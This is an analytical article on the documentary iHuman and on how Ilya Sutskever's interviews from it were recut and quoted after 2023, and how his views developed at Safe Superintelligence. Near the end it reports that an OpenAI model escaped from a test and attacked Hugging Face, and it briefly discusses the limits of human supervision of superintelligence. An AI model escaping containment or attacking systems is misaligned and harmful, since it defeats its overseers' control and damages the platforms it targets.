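The caption is weak evidence of bias. It shows that Hessen Schei asked and the companies chose not to answer, and the film would have looked less fair if she had left it out. But a director refused by Google's press office can still find someone else to make the case, such as an economist who thinks free search is worth the adverts, or a police chief who believes that crime forecasts save lives.

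IDFA promised "a wide range of views" in the film, from Schmidhuber's optimism to the caution of Kara Swisher and Philip Alston. The Göteborg Film Festival went further and advertised "completely different standpoints". Festivals write such notes to sell tickets, so these descriptions aren't neutral. Filmuforia's review also mentions a wide range of views, but the sentence follows IDFA's almost word for word, so it isn't independent support.

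Still, the festivals are partly right. Schmidhuber, Goertzel and Sutskever are not sceptical about AI. Cinema Bang's description fits the lawyers and whistleblowers much better than the engineers.

Schmidhuber is optimistic about an intelligence that goes beyond humanity, and regards himself as a stepping stone towards it. Ny Tid compared him to Dr Ford in the television series *Westworld*, the robot engineer who quietly plans his own creations' rebellion. Viewers worried about losing a job or about a police database will find little comfort in his optimism, which probably makes the film more frightening. A useful optimist would have argued that AI will be good for ordinary people and explained how to keep the harms small.

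None of the leading AI researchers in the film argues that AGI may be a very long way off. Schmidhuber, Goertzel, Russell and Sutskever disagree about whether it will be good for people, but all of them take the prospect seriously. Hessen Schei told Business Doc Europe that "a lot of people don't believe" machines will soon match humans, but that she did. Given how far AI has come since, her judgement looks better now than it did in 2019. But a documentary that asks whether people should be afraid would have been stronger with one good sceptic whose objections Sutskever had to answer.

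The charge of one-sidedness is about half right. The film gives substantial time to people who want AGI, and the festivals were entitled to say so. But on advertising, policing and the power of large companies, it argues only the critics' side, and Schmidhuber's presence doesn't change that.

### Scores, later reviews and "Elon Musk's OpenAI"

In April 2026 the film had a score of 60% on Rotten Tomatoes, which counted three of its five reviews as favourable. One more review would have moved the score to 67% or 50%. An earlier version of the page shows the same 60% beside only four reviews, which is impossible because four reviews can only give a multiple of 25%. Four of the five critics also gave marks, and their average of 73% looks more favourable than the site's score. None of the quoted extracts is hostile.

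The fifth review, by Eddie Harrison of film-authority.com, appeared in April 2026, more than six years after the premiere. Harrison gave the film four stars out of five and recommended it to anyone worried about how technology may affect "our current predicament". Calum Cooper of In Their Own League had given it three in July 2024 and found it thought-provoking. Both wrote after ChatGPT had made AI widely familiar, and both still thought the film worth watching. They are only two critics, and Harrison was addressing people who were already worried, but their reviews suggest that the film has held up better than its statistics.

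Several early reviews made small errors about OpenAI and Sutskever. In 2019 Business Doc Europe introduced Sutskever as chief scientist at "Elon Musk's OpenAI", and Take One also called OpenAI Musk's company. Musk had helped to found and fund it, but left its board in February 2018. By the time of the premiere, Sam Altman was running OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed to invest $1 billion in it. The error is relevant because the film is about who controls AI, and OpenAI soon became much more important. Filmuforia described Sutskever as a "psychographic specialist", apparently confusing him with Kosinski, and both Ny Tid and Halifax Bloggers misspelled his name.

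### Two documentaries from 2026

Two films shown at Sundance in January 2026 each take up one half of the subject of *iHuman*. *The AI Doc* is about catastrophe. According to RogerEbert.com's *AI Doc Sundance Documentary Review*, Tristan Harris, co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, says in it that he has friends working on AI risk who think "their kids won't see high school". *Ghost in the Machine*, directed by Valerie Veatch, is about power and ideology. According to Goldsmiths' *AI's deep political project revealed in new documentary*, Veatch traces AI back to early twentieth-century eugenicists, who ranked people by race, class, disability and supposed fitness and called the result science. Hessen Schei covers both subjects in *iHuman* but doesn't set them against each other. She asks who owns AI and what they do with it, but mostly accepts the engineers' account of what intelligence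 is and where it is heading. Someone persuaded by Veatch's history would want to question that account too, including the idea of a machine that stands above humans on a single scale.

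## The Sutskever interviews in circulation since 2023

On 2 November 2023, almost four years after the premiere of *iHuman*, the Guardian published a short film made from Hessen Schei's interviews with Sutskever on YouTube. The editors left out the lawyers, whistleblowers and other researchers, as well as Hessen Schei's questions, so Sutskever seems to be thinking aloud.

Viewers liked hearing Sutskever speak without interruption. One wrote under the video that other interviews were question and answer, while this one had "his full flow of thought, uninterrupted by others". But the editors largely created that flow. Hessen Schei filmed him between 2016 and 2019, and viewers can't tell which sentences he spoke together, which he spoke years apart, or what she had asked him.

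### Old remarks, new headlines

The editors also added news audio from 2023. Right after Sutskever mentions "infinitely stable dictatorships", a newsreader says that more than 1,300 technology leaders and researchers want a pause in AI development. They had signed an open letter from Max Tegmark's Future of Life Institute that March. After Sutskever explains deep learning, another voice introduces ChatGPT. A third reports that Microsoft researchers see an early and incomplete AGI in GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023. The short then defines AGI, and Sutskever says there is some probability of it happening "pretty soon".

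OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, about three years after the last of these interviews. In 2019, text from its best language model, GPT-2, often became incoherent within a page, and saying that AGI might be close was bold. When an edit places the same words straight after a report about GPT-4, they sound like a cautious comment on that model, and "soon" seems to count from 2023.

The age of the material is obvious at one point, when Sutskever says that "right now" not many people have realised how much faster computers for AI will become. That was reasonable in 2019, but in the short it follows the news that more than a thousand people in the industry are alarmed enough to want a pause.

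The Guardian gives the dates in its description of the video, but also says that Sutskever spoke "as he was developing the chat language model". He can't have been developing ChatGPT in 2016, because OpenAI's first GPT model appeared in June 2018, and even that continued a text rather than holding a conversation. Five days after the Guardian's video, News in Levels' *AI scientist documentary* (2023), a retelling for people learning English, simplified this to "the time when he is making the chat model". It also described Hessen Schei and Sutskever as "two men", though Hessen Schei is a woman.

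### The firing of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023, fifteen days after the short appeared, OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Sutskever, a board member, had voted for the removal, and by the next day attention was turning to him (Fortune, 2023).

There was little footage of Sutskever to watch. MIT Technology Review had interviewed him in October, and an extract in Lifeboat Foundation's *Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI’s chief scientist, on his hopes and fears* describes him as rarely giving interviews and pausing for a long time before he answers. The Guardian published a polished film of him explaining his beliefs. Within days, David Varga posted a transcript on the forum LessWrong, recommending the video as a "strong vibey insight" into Sutskever's thinking and a guide to how the public might see him.

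The video had 221,000 views when Varga posted. A copy of the YouTube page from 14 May 2024 shows 650,823, so about two-thirds of the views up to that point came after the crisis began. The crisis didn't necessarily cause them. The first 221,000 took less than three weeks, and the next 430,000 took almost six months, averaging about 2,400 a day. Some viewers came because of the firing, as one of them says in the comments, but the two totals don't show how many.

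That commenter guessed that Sutskever wanted "to take it slow" while Altman wanted to make money from AGI. Another thought Sutskever might have made "a pivotal step toward alignment practices this week". The short makes these guesses easy to believe because it shows Sutskever worried about AGI and about racing to build it, but he gave the interviews at least four years before the vote, and they contain nothing about Altman.

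Sutskever gave his own account in May 2026, when he testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's conversion into a for-profit company. According to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026), he had spent about a year collecting evidence of a "consistent pattern of lying" by Altman to give to the board, and had been considering removing him for at least that long. Fortune (2026) reports that his memo to the board also accused Altman of setting executives against one another.

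Safety was less directly involved. 97.9 WEVE, an American radio station, quotes Sutskever's testimony that Altman's conduct was "not conducive to any grand goal", including safe AGI. Sutskever had also helped to lead OpenAI's superalignment team, which worked on the safety of future models. He said the team was doing the company's most important work "for the long term", according to *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*. The commenters were therefore partly right, but the quarrel he described was mainly about trust and only partly about how fast to go. In August 2026, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* still gave the simpler account that the dispute was ideological, with Sutskever for safety and Altman for profit.

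Sutskever missed most of the speculation. According to Calcalist, he testified that he deliberately stayed off the internet that weekend and did not know at first that OpenAI's employees were in revolt. He then signed the letter calling for Altman's return because he feared the company would otherwise be destroyed.

### Quoting him for and against

ControlAI, a group that campaigns against the development of superintelligence, keeps a list of warnings by people in the AI industry. The group quotes Sutskever saying that AGI won't actively hate humans but will be too powerful, and ends the quotation at "a good analogy would be the way humans treat animals".

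ControlAI's version is accurate, but leaving out the highway changes what it suggests. A reader who sees only "the way humans treat animals" may well think of slaughterhouses, where people harm animals on purpose, rather than a road. ControlAI also omits "by default" and "truly autonomous", which turns a conditional forecast about one kind of system into a forecast about AI in general.

ControlAI dates the remark to November 2019, when *iHuman* premiered, but Sutskever may have said it up to three years earlier. That date is still much closer than 2023, the year viewers of the Guardian short would probably guess.

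*AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on the website of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, lists a Sutskever quotation under 2023 that is unrelated to the film. In it, he warns that superintelligence could lead to "the disempowerment of humanity or even human extinction" and could arrive this decade. He adds that current alignment methods depend on people supervising AI, and that people won't be able to supervise systems much smarter than they are.

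The page gives no source for the quotation, which comes from OpenAI's July 2023 announcement of the superalignment team. Sutskever wrote the announcement with Jan Leike, hence the "we" in "we believe it could arrive this decade". The site's quotation starts just after the two men say that superintelligence could help solve many of the world's most important problems. This text is far more useful to Yudkowsky and Soares than the highway analogy because it mentions extinction, gives a rough date and explains why existing methods would fail.

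Garrison Lovely used the same interviews to illustrate optimism in *Can Humanity Survive AI?*, published in Jacobin in January 2024. In a discussion of techno-optimists who imagine an AI-powered utopia, Lovely quotes Sutskever's promise that AI will solve employment, disease and poverty. Lovely dates the interviews correctly and includes the next sentence, in which Sutskever says that AI will also create new problems. The article omits the problems he then lists, including automated weapons and permanent dictatorships, which few utopians would mention right after such a promise. "Solve employment" is also an odd promise from someone trying to build a machine that does every job better than people, and it may have confused readers of Jacobin, a socialist magazine.

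Later in the article, Lovely describes AI workers multiplying into the billions and improving their own designs, and, to show how far this could go, says that Sutskever "thinks it's likely" that solar panels and data centres will cover the Earth. The present tense makes a remark at least four years old sound like Sutskever's current opinion, although Lovely dated the interviews correctly earlier.

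ControlAI and Lovely can both quote Sutskever honestly because he expects both enormous benefits and enormous dangers. In the short, his remarks about curing poverty and about dictatorships are only two sentences apart. Quoting only one makes him sound like either a prophet of doom or a salesman, which is easier to use in an argument than his full view.

Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI* (2025) reports that in 2023 Sutskever told his team, "We're definitely going to build a bunker before we release AGI". *OpenAI ex-chief scientist planned for a doomsday bunker* (Hetzner and Ivanova, 2025) explains that he thought researchers would need protection because governments would want the technology so badly. He added that going into the bunker would be optional. A book about Sutskever from the computing publisher Manning treats "What did Ilya see?", the question people asked online after the board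 crisis, as a symbol of uncertainty about advanced AI.

The press also uses newer quotations. In September 2026, Afifi-Sabet (2026), in *Quote of the day by ex-OpenAI chief scientist*, chose a line from a speech Sutskever gave in 2025, that one day "AI will do all the things that we can do", and called it a staggering prediction. It is close to the definition of AGI in the Guardian short, so he had been working towards such a machine, on camera, since the late 2010s. The Decoder's *OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever believes AI will shape everyone's life* quotes him going on to say that AI will greatly affect people's lives "whether you like it or not". ControlAI, whose list runs to February 2026, is the clearest case of a campaign still using the old interviews.

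### A new company in the race

Sutskever told MIT Technology Review in October 2023 that his new priority was to stop a superintelligence from going rogue. He left OpenAI in May 2024 and founded Safe Superintelligence a month later with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. Fortune (2024) quotes their statement that safe superintelligence was "our mission, our name, and our entire product road map". According to GZERO Media's *What is “safe” superintelligence?*, Sutskever told journalists that he meant "safe" as in nuclear safety, not as in "trust and safety", internet companies' term for content moderation.

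In the old interviews, Sutskever had warned about teams racing to build AGI, and now he had started another such team. His answer was to sell nothing until the company had built a superintelligence, so it wouldn't have to compete for customers every day. That removes one reason to hurry, but a company that wants to be at the frontier still has to keep up with its rivals.

He has since become less sure of the plan. In November 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel interviewed him for about an hour and a half and asked whether he still meant to go straight to superintelligence. He answered "Maybe", according to Patel's published transcript, *Ilya Sutskever*. He now places more importance on releasing AI gradually, because people can't imagine powerful AI until they see it. Patel suggested that gradual release could also make AI safer, since aircraft and software became safer because people used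 them, noticed the failures and fixed them. Rohin Shah similarly hopes that engineers will learn from small failures before they face large ones.

### From animals to sentient life

In the conversation with Patel, Sutskever also says he would like companies to build an AI that is "robustly aligned to care about sentient life specifically", meaning everything that can feel. He thinks this might be easier to build than an AI that cares only about humans.

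Sutskever's argument starts with human empathy for animals. A brain has to model others to predict what they will do, and the most efficient way is to reuse the circuits with which it models itself. He thinks empathy emerges from this reuse, and mentions mirror neurons, which respond both when an animal acts and when it watches another do the same. He says an AI will itself be sentient, so its concern could extend to other sentient beings in the same way.

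Sutskever offers no argument that the AI will be sentient. Understanding someone from the inside also doesn't always produce kindness, since a good con artist understands his victims that way. Sutskever partly concedes that his example is weak when he says of people's empathy for animals that "you might argue it's not big enough, but it exists".

Patel raises a different objection. If there are eventually trillions of sentient AIs, humans will be a tiny fraction of sentient life, and an AI that cares about all of it may not put them first. Sutskever accepts that caring about all sentient life may not be the best criterion, but he wants it on a short list of ideas for companies to consider. He later gives "care for people" and "democratic" as other possible aims.

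None of this revises the highway analogy, which described how AI would treat people by default, because the new proposal is about what to build instead. But the analogy shows how demanding the proposal is, since an AI with only as much empathy for people as Sutskever's road builders have for animals would still build the road.

Sutskever has widened his view of whom the AI should care about from humans to all sentient life. In the old interviews an AGI had to "care deeply for humans", and while he was still at OpenAI he hoped for an AI that "loves humanity", as quoted in U of T Magazine's *Heard It Through the AI*. The wider goal may be easier to reach, if he is right about empathy, but it also gives people less protection. An AI that weighed everyone's interests equally could build the highway without violating its values if enough other AIs needed it.

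Sutskever still holds to the other half of the analogy, that AGI will be too powerful. "The whole problem is the power," he tells Patel, and he warns that people might dislike the results even if a sufficiently powerful system single-mindedly pursued something as sensible as caring for sentient life. He would like a cap on the power of the strongest systems, but he isn't sure how to do it.

### Later dates and a different kind of AGI

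Sutskever tells Patel that a system able to learn as well as a human, and so to become superhuman, is "like 5 to 20" years away, which means 2030 to 2045. In the film he expected dramatically more intelligent systems in 10 or 15 years, or by 2034 at the latest, and in July 2023 he thought superintelligence could arrive this decade. The three forecasts describe slightly different things, but his timeline had not become shorter, even though AI had improved enormously in the meantime.

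His reason is that current models "generalize dramatically worse than people". They need far more examples, and their skill in one area carries over poorly to others. He expects the present methods to keep improving for a while and then "peter out". A year later there is little sign of that, though his forecast leaves plenty of time for it.

Sutskever also now rejects the Guardian short's definition of AGI. By that standard, he points out, "a human being is not an AGI", because people start out unable to do most jobs and have to learn them. He now imagines something like a brilliant 15-year-old who knows little and can be sent off to become a programmer or a doctor. It would still make mistakes after its release, which would give people a chance to correct it but also mean they couldn't finish testing it beforehand.

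His next public statement about the company's progress was more confident. In July 2026 Nvidia invested a reported $5 billion in Safe Superintelligence and agreed to supply it with about ten times the computing power it had before. According to *英伟达给 GPT 之父Ilya Sutskever花了50亿美元* (余, 2026), Sutskever said that the company had research worth scaling up and that a large Nvidia computer would let it do so. Nvidia had seen some of this secret research before it invested.

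Sutskever had also told Patel that AI companies would become "much more paranoid" once AI began to feel powerful, and that fierce competitors would start working together on safety. On the day of the investment, Nvidia announced an alliance with Microsoft, IBM and others to share safety tools, after an OpenAI model escaped from a test and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, presumably the competitors Sutskever had in mind, did not join.

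Four months later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, unexpectedly took a position similar to Sutskever's wish for a cap on power. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they now want AI laboratories to agree on limits to how intelligent their systems become, with safeguards in place before each further step. The limits would do little good unless every leading laboratory, including Sutskever's, accepted them.
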